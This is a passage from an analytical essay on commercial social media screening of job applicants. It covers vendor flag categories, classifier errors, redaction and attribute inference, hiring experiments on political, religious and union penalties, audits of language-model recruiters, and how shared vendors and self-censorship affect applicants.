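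The vendors differ most on politics. Ferretly has a category for political statements, which covers those about politicians, policies and issues such as abortion or immigration, even if they aren't abusive. Fama's checks exclude political affiliations, according to Asurint's *Social Media Screening in Recruitment*. Rogers explains in *Social Media Screening* that Social Intelligence, which Fama bought in 2023, flags a political post only if the post also contains something racist, violent, illegal or sexually explicit.

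| Vendor | Political content | Religious content |
|---|---|---|
| Ferretly | Flags it in a category of its own | No separate category; flags abuse of religious groups as prejudice |
| Fama | Does not flag personal opinions | Removes the applicant's religion; flags intolerance |
| Social Intelligence | Flags it only alongside racist, violent, illegal or sexual content | Leaves out the applicant's religion; flags abuse of religious groups |
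| Global Background Screening | Lists "Political Speech" as a derogatory indicator | Does not allow religious affiliation as a search term |

None of the four has a category for religious belief. But a classifier can still flag an applicant's statement of religious doctrine, for example about homosexuality, as an attack on a protected group.

Fama's *What to Include in Social Media Screening Policies*, a template for employers, excludes political beliefs only if they "do not intersect with workplace risks". The employer has a large say in what counts as a workplace risk, because it can add keywords and upload its code of conduct, from which Fama's software builds the flag settings. The template lists race, age, religion, gender, disability and sexual orientation as protected characteristics to remove, but not union membership. If an employer added a union's name as a keyword, it would therefore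 be up to the vendor to object.

Ferretly's political category would pick up Martin's posts about disability benefits. His photo of the pill box fits its "Drug Image" category, which covers pictures of pills and syringes. A category meant to find drug abuse can therefore show an employer evidence of a medical condition. The self-harm category carries a similar risk. It covers mentions of other people's suicides as well as an applicant's own intentions, so it could flag a post mourning a friend or reveal that the applicant has been ill. Fama says it looks for promotion or abuse of drugs and leaves out posts about recovery, which is a better rule if the classifier can apply it.

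### Errors on irony, quotation and dialect

Martin quotes the insult in full, so a classifier that looks for abusive language has to use the rest of the post to detect that he is condemning it. Kristina Gligorić and colleagues found in 2024 that even recent language models often failed to distinguish using harmful words from mentioning them, and that hate speech detectors therefore flagged posts written to oppose hate speech. Irony creates the same difficulty, without quotation marks as a clue.

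Classifiers can make more errors on posts written in African American English. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as they were other tweets. The bias came from the people who had labelled the training data. Labellers marked fewer such tweets offensive when the researchers told them about the dialect. Newer models may do better. Both studies tested general research systems, so they show what errors a hiring product could make but not how often it makes them.

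Fama (2026) announced a patent covering algorithms "trained on inter-rater agreements", meaning that the training draws on how far different people agree about a post. This removes one person's eccentric judgements, but the algorithms can still learn a misunderstanding that most of the raters share.

Human review should catch many of these mistakes. Fama says that trained analysts check every flagged item, while Ferretly offers analysts as an option. If an employer declines that option, the classifier's errors stay in the report. Reviewing flagged items also doesn't catch harmful posts that the classifier missed, because nobody checks the unflagged posts.

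On its page for one product, Fama says audits found its reports "over 99.95% accurate", but it does not define accuracy. If the figure applies to whole reports, one in 2,000 contains an error, or 22,500 in 45 million. If it applies to individual posts, the system misreads an average of one post for an applicant with 2,000 posts, and the chance of at least one error is 63% if errors are independent. Most of those errors would have to be missed misconduct, because Fama flags only about 6% of applicants.

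Seitz, in *'They're spending a lot of money on this software'*, describes a TikTok video in which a job applicant who makes cybersecurity content showed a 300-page report, allegedly from Fama, that rated tweets she had liked as good or bad. The report marked several as "Bad" because they contained swear words. This is one undated and unconfirmed case, and Fama may have changed its product since.

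### The report and what redaction leaves in

The employer receives the flagged items with a summary. Fama's *From Feedback to Innovation* describes a redesigned report with an explanation of each flag, links to the profiles and three charts that compare the applicant with everyone else the employer has screened. Ferretly's reports show a count for each type of behaviour.

Mones says "We're not scoring people" and denies that Fama's product is an automated tool for making employment decisions. But the charts come close to a score, since they show an employer how one person compares with others. Under the definition given earlier, the product is also an automated decision system whenever its report helps determine who gets the job.

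The 6.45% flag rate comes from Fama's *The State of Misconduct at Work in 2025*, released in March 2026. The rate was 34% higher than the year before. Online harassment and trolling made up 37.2% of the flagged behaviour, intolerance 23.9% and sexually explicit misconduct 17.8%. Reports with at least one flag had ten on average, down from 18.

Fama calls all of this misconduct, but the 6.45% overall rate measures what its classifiers and analysts flagged. That rate is also hard to reconcile with Fama's rates for individual industries. Six of its nine sectors have rates above 11%, and media and entertainment reaches 33.6%. For the overall rate to be 6.45%, at least 43% of the screenings must have come from outside those six sectors, even if none of those screenings produced a flag. That is possible, but Fama does not explain the difference.

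Before sending a report, Fama removes information about protected characteristics. This works well for a profile line that states someone's religion, but less well when the flagged post is itself the evidence, as with the photo of the pill box, or when several harmless details together suggest something that none reveals alone.

The arithmetic of such an inference is simple. Let $T$ mean that the applicant has some trait, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be how many times more common two clues are among people who have the trait than among people who do not. If the clues are independent within each group, the odds become

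$$\frac{\Pr\{T \mid \text{clues}\}}{\Pr\{\text{not } T \mid \text{clues}\}} = \frac{\Pr\{T\}}{\Pr\{\text{not } T\}} \times L_1 \times L_2$$

Suppose 1 applicant in 100 has epilepsy, and people with epilepsy are 40 times as likely as others to follow an epilepsy charity and three times as likely to post a picture of pills. For someone who has done both, the odds of having epilepsy are $\frac{1}{99} \times 40 \times 3$, or about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55%. These invented numbers show how a system could calculate that someone probably has epilepsy even though the person never disclosed it, and it would calculate the same for Martin, who does not have it.

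In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to show how much such clues can reveal. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. It did so 88% of the time for a gay man and a straight man, even though fewer than 5% of the gay users had connections to explicitly gay groups. To learn what each like predicted, the model needed data on a large set of people whose traits were already known.

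Language models have removed that requirement. Someone can paste a person's posts into a general-purpose model and ask for the author's age, income or home town. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that such requests look harmless, so the models' safety training does not usually lead them to refuse. In their tests, open-source models inferred about half of the attributes correctly. They cut this to below 5% by rewriting the revealing words and adding a string of text that makes the model refuse to answer. Martin would have had to make these changes before publishing his posts.

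Redaction protects some traits much better than others. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer eight attributes from Reddit-style texts before and after a commercial tool masked the explicit identifiers.

| Attribute | Correct on original text | Correct after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89% | 79% |
| Income | 74% | 76% |
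| Location | 59% | 10% |
| Age | 50% | 38% |
| All eight attributes | 65% | 41% |

Masking place names hid where people lived but did almost nothing to hide their gender or income, because clues to those traits appear throughout the text. The gender result is less impressive than it looks, since guessing would be right about half the time. Shen and colleagues did not test disability, religion or politics, so their figures support the general claim that posts reveal undisclosed traits but don't show how well a model could detect epilepsy.

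Neither Fama nor Ferretly advertises a prediction of applicants' disabilities. Khan and colleagues imagined a system that feeds social media data straight into a hiring model, whereas these checks pass on a few flagged posts. The closest feature to inferring a protected trait is a map on which Ferretly shows an applicant's inferred locations and any connection to countries it classes as foreign adversaries or under sanctions. The places someone posts from can easily act as a proxy for national origin. An employer could also infer protected traits itself by reading the report or giving it to a language model.

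### The employer's decision

Both vendors leave the decision to the employer. In its template, Fama tells the employer to weigh how serious the conduct was, how closely it relates to the job, how old the posts are, and whether they form a pattern. The template also forbids recruiters to look applicants up themselves, because doing so would show them everything the vendor would have removed.

A careful reviewer following this template would probably dismiss the flags on Martin's report, because the pill box is irrelevant to answering phones and the quoted insult makes sense in context. But the template depends on someone having time to read the posts. An employer with hundreds of applicants could reject everyone with a flag, which would make the classifier's threshold the hiring rule. Martin's chance of selection would then fall to zero because of a photo, a quotation and some remarks about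 benefits, and the whole fall would count as a speech or association penalty.

Even a careful employer cannot tell from a flagged post that the matching software picked the wrong account, unless it checks the profile or asks the applicant. American law gives applicants a right to dispute such errors, and *Fama Technologies*, from the US regulator the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains how they can request their file. Even when the software finds the right account and labels the posts correctly, that does not show whether the posts predict how the applicant will behave at work.

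### Screening after hiring

Some checks continue after a person is hired. Ferretly can read new public posts on a schedule the employer sets and email a summary when it flags one. Phyllo offers daily screening, and Fama sells Pulse Employee Screening for current employees.

Repetition multiplies the chances of a mistake. If a weekly check has a 0.5% chance of producing a false flag, the chance of at least one in a year is

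$$1 - 0.995^{52} \approx 23\%$$

assuming that each week's errors are independent. A wrong match is worse, because the software will keep reading the stranger's account until somebody corrects it.

The consequences also change once a person has the job. Under Fama's template, the employer may respond to a verified risk by restricting an employee's work, placing them on leave, dismissing them or asking them to remove content. If the bank hired Martin, it could ask him to take down a post as well as penalise him for writing it.

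## Evidence that posts and memberships affect who is hired

Martin's chances at the bank depend on how employers react to what they read. Few managers will admit to rejecting people for their religion, politics or union, so researchers run correspondence experiments, in which they send fictitious applications to real vacancies, vary one detail at random and count the replies. If the applications are otherwise equivalent, the gap in replies estimates $\Delta$, the speech or association penalty, at the interview stage, but it doesn't show who would have got the job.

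Most of these experiments put the affiliation on the résumé, which makes the result harder to interpret. Employers may be reacting partly to the applicant's decision to mention a party or union there, which can seem tactless or combative. The applicant makes no such decision when an employer searches Facebook and finds the same affiliation.

### Religion and sexual orientation on Facebook

For *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) applied for 4,173 American jobs in 2013, most of them technical, managerial or analytic. Each employer received one application from one of four fictitious men with the same qualifications. The résumé did not mention religion or sexual orientation and had no link to Facebook. An employer who searched for the man's name would find a profile that presented him as Christian or Muslim, or as gay or straight, through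 his stated interests, favourite quotations and background image. Acquisti and Fong assembled the profiles from material real students had posted.

Employers invited the gay candidate to interview 10.7% of the time and the straight candidate 10.6%. They invited the Muslim candidate 11.0% of the time and the Christian candidate 12.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was much larger in the ten states that voted most heavily Republican in 2012, where the Christian candidate's rate was 17.3% and the Muslim candidate's 2.3%. But only 184 of the employers were in those states, split among four candidates, so these rates represent 9 invitations from 52 applications for the Christian and 1 from 44 for the Muslim. Acquisti and Fong calculate that if 30% of employers searched online, those who did would have to invite the Christian about 52% of the time and the Muslim about 2% to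 produce a gap this size. That is hard to believe of any group of employers, so chance probably exaggerated the gap. The pattern was similar when employers were compared by county (22.6% and 6.3% in Republican counties), which makes it less likely that the whole difference is due to chance. In Democratic counties the two candidates did equally well.

The Muslim candidate's profile also listed Arabic among his languages, so some employers may have been reacting to his presumed ethnicity.

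The result for the gay candidate conflicts with an earlier experiment. In 2005 the sociologist András Tilcsik sent pairs of résumés to 1,769 job postings in seven American states. One applicant in each pair had been treasurer of a gay campus organisation and the other of a left-wing group, so that employers who disliked left-wing activists would mark down both. Employers invited 7.2% of the applicants from the gay organisation to interview and 11.5% of the others, and most of the difference came from Texas, Florida and Ohio. Contexts' *Discrimination against queer-perceived women* describes an experiment with women's résumés that found a gap of similar size. Employers contacted 12% of the women whose résumés suggested they were queer, 5 percentage points fewer than the others.

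Acquisti and Fong suggest that attitudes to gay people had improved by 2013. Another possible reason is that every employer who read Tilcsik's résumés saw the membership, while only some of theirs looked at Facebook. From Google and LinkedIn statistics they estimate that at least 10% of employers searched for the candidates online, and probably about 29%. If a share $s$ of employers see the profile, and the penalty among those who see it is $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$, the experiment measures

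$$\Delta = s \times \Delta_{\text{seen}}$$

provided that employers who search are otherwise like the rest. A penalty as large as Tilcsik's, 4.3 points, would then show up as $0.29 \times 4.3$, or about 1.2 points. With roughly 1,000 applications per candidate, chance alone often produces a gap that big. The experiment therefore shows that a gay man's Facebook profile cost him little on average in 2013, but it can't show that employers who read the profile ignored it.

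### Party affiliation

Politics has received less attention than religion or race. Moens, of Ghent University, points out that a review of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020 included only one on political affiliation.

For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2014) sent 1,200 résumés to 400 employers in 2012. Half the study was in conservative Collin County, Texas, and half in liberal Alameda County, California. The applicants were recent graduates with names that most people would assume belonged to white men. Each employer received three résumés. One applicant had worked on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, one on John McCain's, and one for a trade organisation with no party connection.

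| County | Republican | No party | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 19.7% | 17.1% | 14.1% |
| Liberal | 7.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |

Across both counties, applicants from the locally unpopular party received significantly fewer callbacks than those with no party, while applicants from the popular party did not receive significantly more. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Gift and Gift used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant, and the liberal county's figures taken alone do not pass even that test. Two counties also cannot represent the whole country.

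A much larger experiment in Sweden found a smaller penalty. Sinclair and Granberg (2026), in *Political discrimination in hiring*, submitted 11,461 applications after the 2022 election and found that listing a party affiliation cut the chance of a positive response by about 2 percentage points. Applicants from left-wing and right-wing parties both received fewer positive responses, though the effect on the right came from applicants who listed the populist Sweden Democrats. The penalty appeared in cities but not in rural areas.

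Arab men in the Swedish experiment had higher reply rates when they disclosed a political party. Perhaps employers took this as a sign that they were settled in Sweden, but that cannot be confirmed from the reply rates. The average penalty of 2 points therefore combines applicants who lost more than that with others who gained.

In a survey experiment with 973 employed Democrats and Republicans, participants seem to have rejected applicants from the other side more because they expected to dislike them than because they expected them to do the job badly. *Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, by Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström, tested the argument, which employers might use to defend a penalty, that someone's politics reveals how well they would work. Participants rated applicants from the other side as only slightly less competent, but were much less willing to cooperate or socialise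 with them. The effect on their hiring judgements was moderate.

Fictitious applications cannot show whether such preferences change who works where. *Politics At Work* (Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso, 2022) used records of real Brazilian firms and found that owners were considerably more likely to employ people from their own party. This is partly because owners hire through friends and acquaintances, who tend to share their politics, but a field experiment and several other tests indicated that owners' political preferences also directly affected hiring.

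### Union membership and union posts

The clearest evidence that an employer will penalise someone for a like or a repost comes from Germany. Nüß (2023), in *Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat*, first tested union membership on the résumé. Between 2017 and 2019 he sent 4,357 firms pairs of applications in which only one applicant listed a union membership. Firms invited 34.0% of the union members to interview and 40.3% of the others.

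In 2021 Nüß sent another 4,531 applications for office jobs, one to each firm, to find out whether employers were reacting to the union or to the applicant's decision to mention it. Some applicants had a Twitter account in their email signature. One version of the account liked and reposted news, football and posts about hobbies. The other also liked and reposted messages from the German trade union confederation and the service workers' union Ver.di. He had run both accounts for 13 months before the experiment and scheduled their activity outside working hours, so that neither applicant would look idle.

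| Application | Number sent | Invited to interview |
|---|---|---|
| No union, no Twitter account | 579 | 31.1% |
| Union membership on the résumé | 571 | 24.7% |
| Twitter account without union posts | 1,696 | 31.1% |
| Same account with union posts | 1,685 | 27.7% |

Having a Twitter account made no difference, but reposting union messages lowered the applicant's chances by 3.4 percentage points, about half as much as listing a membership did. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 6.5 points.

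This penalty is also an average over employers who opened the account and employers who did not. Nüß planned the experiment on the assumption that about a third of hiring managers would open it. If he was right, the penalty among those who opened it was about 10 points. If just over half opened it, the penalty among them was 6.4 points, the same as for a membership listed on the résumé.

Employers may reject union supporters because they expect them to ask for higher pay. Nüß checked whether firms were more likely to ask union supporters about wages, and found no difference. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because only 3.1% of employers asked anyone about wages, and a firm that expected a high demand could have rejected the applicant without asking. He attributes the penalty to employers' fear that hiring union members will help a union organise the workplace. In the résumé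 experiment, the penalty was larger in bigger firms and in sectors with many union members, and he found none in firms with fewer than six employees.

*Hiring Discrimination against Pro-Union Applicants*, by Baert and Omey, had found a similar effect in Belgium with a much smaller sample. In 2013 and 2014 they sent two applications to each of 280 vacancies in Flanders, one from a member of a union's youth wing and the other from a member of a drama club. Employers invited 40 of the union members, 22% fewer than the 51 drama club members they invited. When all positive reactions were counted, including requests for more information, the totals were 80 and 86, a difference that could be due to chance. As in Germany, the penalty was larger in highly unionised sectors, but it had no clear relation to firm size.

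*Blacklist or Short List* (Kreisberg and Wilmers, 2022), an American experiment, found that employers called back union supporters as often as other applicants for entry-level jobs that did not require a degree. Kreisberg and Wilmers suggest that American unions have become so weak that employers no longer bother to keep their supporters out. This fits the European pattern of larger penalties where unions are stronger. But according to Nüß, their sample was 1,025 applications, all in Chicago, which is too few to rule out a penalty of a few points.

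### Language models as recruiters

Khan and colleagues' example concerned disability, and there is some evidence that human employers in Sweden penalise applicants whose work history suggests one. In 2024 Ahmed, Granberg and colleagues reported on 768 applications for cleaning jobs, some from people who had worked at Samhall, a state-owned company that employs disabled people. Employers responded positively to 28% of those applicants and 34% of the others. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a simple comparison.

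In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Kate Glazko and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rank a researcher's CV against longer versions of it for a student research job. Each longer version added a scholarship, an award, a seat on a panel and membership of a student organisation, all connected with a disability. The six longer versions covered disability in general, deafness, blindness, autism, depression and cerebral palsy, and GPT-4 compared each with the original ten times.

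The additions were achievements, so a sensible recruiter would have preferred the longer CV or treated the two as equal. GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first in only 15 of the 60 comparisons. Some of its explanations were plainly wrong. One was that a CV with an autism leadership award placed less emphasis on leadership. When the researchers gave the model written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people, it ranked the longer CV first 37 times. The improvement varied between CVs, and the model still usually ranked some of the disability-related ones below the original.

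This is close to the system Khan and colleagues imagined, because the additions that lowered the applicant's rank included membership of a student organisation that suggested a disability. But the study used only one CV and one job, and the four additions always appeared together, so nobody can tell how much the membership contributed. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4 several times since.

Later audits do not settle whether newer models would do the same. *ABLEIST*, an October 2025 paper by Mahika Phutane and colleagues, examined 2,820 hiring scenarios generated by six language models. It found more harmful language about disabled candidates than about others, including tokenism and praise for being inspirational. It did not measure which candidates the models preferred, as Glazko and colleagues had, and a model can write condescendingly about a candidate it ranks first.

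In 2025, David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between pairs of CVs with men's and women's names. He swapped the names so that each CV appeared under both, and all the models favoured the women. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" beside a name slightly raised that candidate's chance of selection, for both men and women. A recruiter who objected to the practice might have marked the candidate down for it. The models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first, so if an audit always lists the same applicant first, the effect of the order will look like a preference for that applicant.

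In 2023 Akshaj Kumar Veldanda and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and other models résumés that differed in race, sex, pregnancy or political affiliation, and asked which job categories each suited. Race and sex made little difference. The models varied in how they handled pregnancy and politics, so an applicant's politics could matter with one model and not with another. None of these four audits tested union membership or religion.

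### Whether a profile predicts job performance

An employer could accept this evidence but argue that online behaviour is relevant to the job. If online behaviour predicted performance, some of the apparent penalty would reflect a real difference in qualifications.

Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues tested this in *Social Media for Selection?*, published online in 2013. They saved the Facebook profiles of college students who were applying for full-time jobs, asked recruiters to rate them, and later asked the students' new supervisors how well the students were performing. The correlations between the recruiters' ratings and job performance ranged from −0.13 to −0.04. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none, so the recruiters did no better than chance and, if anything, slightly worse. The ratings' correlations with whether the students left their jobs were between −0.01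 and 0.01. The ratings also tended to favour women and white applicants.

In 2020 Liwen Zhang and colleagues, who also reviewed the 266 job seekers' Facebook pages mentioned earlier, tested whether adding structure to recruiters' assessments would improve them. The recruiters' ratings still did not predict job performance or the intention to leave. A 2012 study by Donald Kluemper and colleagues found some relation between raters' judgements of personality from Facebook and job performance, but its sample of employed people was small.

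These studies undermine the practice of judging applicants by an impression of their pages. They are less informative about the checks that Fama and Ferretly sell, which search for specific conduct such as threats or harassment. Such conduct is rare, so a study of a few hundred students would include too few cases to show whether it predicts misconduct at work. A threat to kill a colleague is a good reason not to hire someone even without evidence that such threats predict misconduct, but employers cannot assume the same of a swear word, a photo of pills or an opinion about disability benefits.

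### A law firm, a construction blacklist and posts about Charlie Kirk

Experiments across many employers find that posts and memberships have small average effects on hiring. Individual cases can involve more severe penalties, but they do not show how common those penalties are.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, was screening applicants for involvement in protests over the war in Gaza. The firm asked applicants about protests they had joined. It also used HireRight, a background-check company, to search social media, news reports and footage of demonstrations. The firm was looking for antisemitic statements and for slogans that it thought Jewish people would find threatening or upsetting. Applicants who had said nothing objectionable could still face scrutiny if others at the same protest had. Joseph Shenker, a senior lawyer at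 the firm, argued that protesters were responsible for the behaviour of those around them.

Those applicants were penalised for association alone. The case concerned hiring, and an outside vendor, HireRight, did some of the searching. That does not establish that software made the judgements, since people can also watch footage and read posts.

The Consulting Association ran a blacklist for the British construction industry from 1993 to 2009 without any such technology. Its card index held files on 3,213 workers, recording their union activity, politics and safety complaints. More than 40 construction companies paid for access. They sent in the names of job applicants, and the association checked them against the cards for about £2.20 a name. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the files in 2009. Many of the workers had gone years without knowing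 why they could not find jobs.

The main effect of this hiring system was to keep people out of work. It used no algorithm but followed the same basic steps as an automated check. Because dozens of companies consulted the same cards, a worker rejected by one could expect to be rejected by the rest. A vendor with thousands of customers could have a similar effect if those customers all rejected applicants for the same flags.

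The job losses after the killing of Charlie Kirk were mostly dismissals. Kirk, an American conservative activist, was shot dead at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. Reuters counted more than 600 people whose employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined them over comments about his death. Some had celebrated it, while others had criticised his views. Many were teachers or other public employees. Activists and members of the public searched for posts, shared screenshots and urged employers to act. These cases therefore show what can happen once an employer learns of a post, but they are not evidence about automated screening or how employers treat applicants.

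### What a commercial check would change

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of commercial social media checks. Employers in Acquisti and Fong's experiment may have used such checks, because some firms already outsourced screening to companies such as HireRight in 2013, but the design cannot separate a recruiter's own search from a vendor's report.

A commercial check increases $s$, the share of employers who see a post. In Nüß's experiment, an unknown share of hiring managers opened the applicant's Twitter account. A vendor reads every public account it can match to the applicant, which brings $s$ close to 1. If the vendor reported the union posts and employers reacted as they did in Germany, the average penalty would rise from 3.4 points to $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$, which is about 10 points if a third of Nüß's managers opened the account.

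Redaction can remove the penalty, because an employer that relies on a vendor and never sees the union posts cannot penalise the applicant for them. Since vendors differ in what they flag, the same applicant could be better off with one check and worse off with another. A check that left out political opinions would hide Martin's posts about disability benefits from a manager who might otherwise have found them on X.

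Fama's published flag rate and accuracy figure do not show which effect is larger. To calculate $\Delta$, a researcher would need to know how many flagged applicants the employers rejected, and how many of those they would have hired without the report.

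## How applicants respond to screening of their speech and associations

Some applicants will say less online, or leave a group, if they expect an employer to look. Studies that use fictitious applications can't measure this, because the researchers decide beforehand what each applicant has posted.

### Weighing a post against a job

Suppose a post is worth $b$ to the person who writes it, measured in money, and a job is worth $V$ more to them than their best alternative. If they believe that the post will lower their chance of getting the job by $\tilde{\Delta}$, they will publish it only if

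$$b > \tilde{\Delta} \times V$$

The same goes for joining a group. $\tilde{\Delta}$ is the person's own estimate of $\Delta$, the speech or association penalty. The two can differ greatly, for example when people stay silent because they heard a rumour of screening, although nobody is checking them.

Secret criteria spread the deterrent over more topics. Suppose Martin writes about fifteen topics and has heard that the bank lowers an applicant's chances by 50 percentage points for posts on three of them, but he doesn't know which three. Any given topic has a one-in-five chance of being on the list, so he expects a post about it to lower his chances by 10 points. If the job is worth $20,000 more than his alternative, that is an expected loss of $2,000 per topic. If writing about each topic is worth only $1,000 to him, he will drop all fifteen. If the bank published its list, he would drop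 only the three topics on it.

A secret list can also deter less speech than a published one. If each topic were worth $5,000 to Martin, he would keep writing about all fifteen while the list was secret and give up three once he had read it. Secret criteria mostly suppress casual speech that people value only slightly, which probably includes much of what they post online.

When applicants stay quiet to protect their job prospects, other people lose too. Martin's advice on Reddit helps other parents, but only he is harmed if an employer objects to it. Suppose a thread is worth $1,000 to him and $200 to each of 30 other parents, for a total of $7,000. If he expects posting it to cost him $2,000, he won't post it, even though its total value is much higher than that.

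*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models a population whose members choose between voicing dissent and censoring themselves under an authority, which can be a government, a social media platform or a corporation. Each person has an amount of dissent they want to express, between 0 and 1, and a level of boldness, which measures how much speaking freely matters to them compared with avoiding punishment. The authority sets how much dissent it tolerates, how closely it watches and how severely it punishes. The main results hold even if people have only a rough idea of these settings.

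When every offence carries the same punishment, people who want to say slightly more than the authority tolerates cut back to the tolerated level. People who want to say much more speak in full, because holding back would be worse for them than the punishment. With tolerance at 0.2, severity and surveillance both at 0.5 and boldness at 1, the line between the two groups is at 0.6. If surveillance rises to 1, so that the authority sees everything, the line moves to 0.7, and people between 0.6 and 0.7 also cut back to the tolerated level.

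An employer that rejects every flagged applicant punishes all offences equally, so in this model mild critics would stay quiet while the strongest critics would keep speaking. If the punishment instead grows with the offence and the authority misses some of what people say, mild dissenters take the small risk of speaking, and those with the strongest views tone down what they say.

Daymude and colleagues also show that an authority can silence everyone without punishing anybody if it detects all dissent, tolerates none of it and threatens a harsh enough punishment. A low rate of rejections over posts is therefore poor evidence that screening does not suppress speech. Fama's 6.45% flag rate, for instance, does not show how many unflagged applicants removed objectionable posts before they were screened and how many never posted any.

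### Five employers and one vendor

What a post costs also depends on how many employers act on the same verdict. In the earlier example of a system that passes every fairness test, a qualified disabled applicant had an 80% chance of selection without a post about disability and a 30% chance with one. Suppose five employers all treat applicants this way. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one offer is

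$$1 - 0.2^5 = 99.97\% \text{ without the post}, \qquad 1 - 0.7^5 = 83.2\% \text{ with it}$$

The post lowers the applicant's chance of finding work by 16.8 points, an expected cost of about $3,400 if the job is worth $20,000 more than the alternative. If all five employers follow one vendor's decision, the applicant has in effect applied only once. The post then lowers the chance from 80% to 30%, and the expected cost rises to $10,000.

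| Separate verdicts among the five employers | Chance of an offer without the post | Chance with the post | Expected cost of posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.97% | 83.2% | about $3,400 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 65.7% | $6,700 |
| 2 | 96.0% | 51.0% | $9,000 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | $10,000 |

An auditor who tested any one of these employers would measure the same 50-point penalty in every row.

How a shared screening vendor affects the penalty for union posts depends on an applicant's chance at each employer and the number of employers they apply to. In Nüß's German experiment, employers invited 31.1% of applicants with an ordinary Twitter account to interview and 27.7% of those whose account included union posts. At those rates, an applicant who sent five independent applications would have an 84.5% chance of at least one invitation without union posts and an 80.2% chance with them, a gap of 4.2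 points. If one vendor made a single decision for all five employers, the gap would be slightly smaller, at 3.4 points. Over twenty applications, independent decisions would shrink the gap to about 0.1 points while a single decision would keep it at 3.4, so applicants who apply widely have the most to lose from a shared vendor.

Real hiring software produces linked rejections. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average, it recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If each position independently rejected applicants at that rate, only about 1 person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection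 rates differ between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues also used each position's own rate and still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

The researchers then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the company's models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52. But people apply for only some kinds of job, so the researchers also limited each person to models for the kinds that similar applicants sought. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, total rejections were about as common as they would be if decisions were independent.

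These figures come from games, not social media. But pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and social media checks similarly draw on the same old posts for each new employer's report. Fama's customers can set their own flags, which would make the verdicts differ more than assumed in the five-employer example.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. They recount the case of Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another rejected. He learned that they all used the same algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not employers share an algorithm. In the five-employer example, sharing cuts even the silent applicant's chance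 from 99.97% to 80%, but that could happen to everyone only if employers left jobs empty.

A penalty shared by all employers can decide who is left without work, even though it doesn't change how many people are left out. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs and ten of them have posted about disability benefits. If every employer uses a ranking that puts those ten last, those ten end up without work. If half the employers ignore the posts, some of the ten will find jobs there and other people will go without. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about groups. They agree that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, sharing a single algorithm guarantees that some group is excluded. However, using separate algorithms doesn't protect applicants if all the employers dislike the same posts.

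Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, call a decision that controls access to many opportunities a bottleneck. They judge its severity by how many people and opportunities it affects and by how strictly it excludes those who fail. A check that thousands of employers buy and read with care affects many people but excludes few. It becomes a severe bottleneck if most of those employers reject anyone it flags.

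### Silence as a way to beat the classifier

Computer scientists study strategic classification, in which people change the data given to a classifier to get a better result. Some of these changes are real improvements, such as learning a skill. Others are gaming, which raises the score without making the person better at the job. Deleting a post is gaming, because Martin would answer the bank's phones just as well afterwards. Researchers usually worry that gaming harms employers, since a score that everyone has learned to manipulate is no longer informative. Gaming also harms applicants and their readers when applicants change their own speech to raise their scores.

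Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which gaming is most rewarding when there is only one test. A trick that works on one test doesn't help on the others, whereas real improvement raises the score a little on all of them. By that reasoning, applicants should have less incentive to game tests when employers use different criteria.

An applicant with no recorded opinions passes Ferretly's political category, an employer's own keyword list and a recruiter's casual search. A greater variety of employers might even increase the pressure to stay silent, because an applicant who wants to keep every option open has to avoid everything that any of them dislikes.

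Hiding information from employers would change these incentives. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Ban The Box?*, model an applicant who decides how much to invest in skills, knowing what the employer will be able to see. Depending on the labour market, hiding part of the applicant's background can help both applicant and employer, harm both, or help one at the other's expense.

### Tirole's model of a bundled score

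Applicants may feel pressure to conform politically even when employers don't care about politics. In *Digital Dystopia* (2020), the economist Jean Tirole shows how this can happen if one score combines political attitudes with something employers do want to know. He calls the paper "an exercise in (social) science fiction". His main example is China's plan for a social credit system, but he applies the same reasoning to democratic majorities and private platforms.

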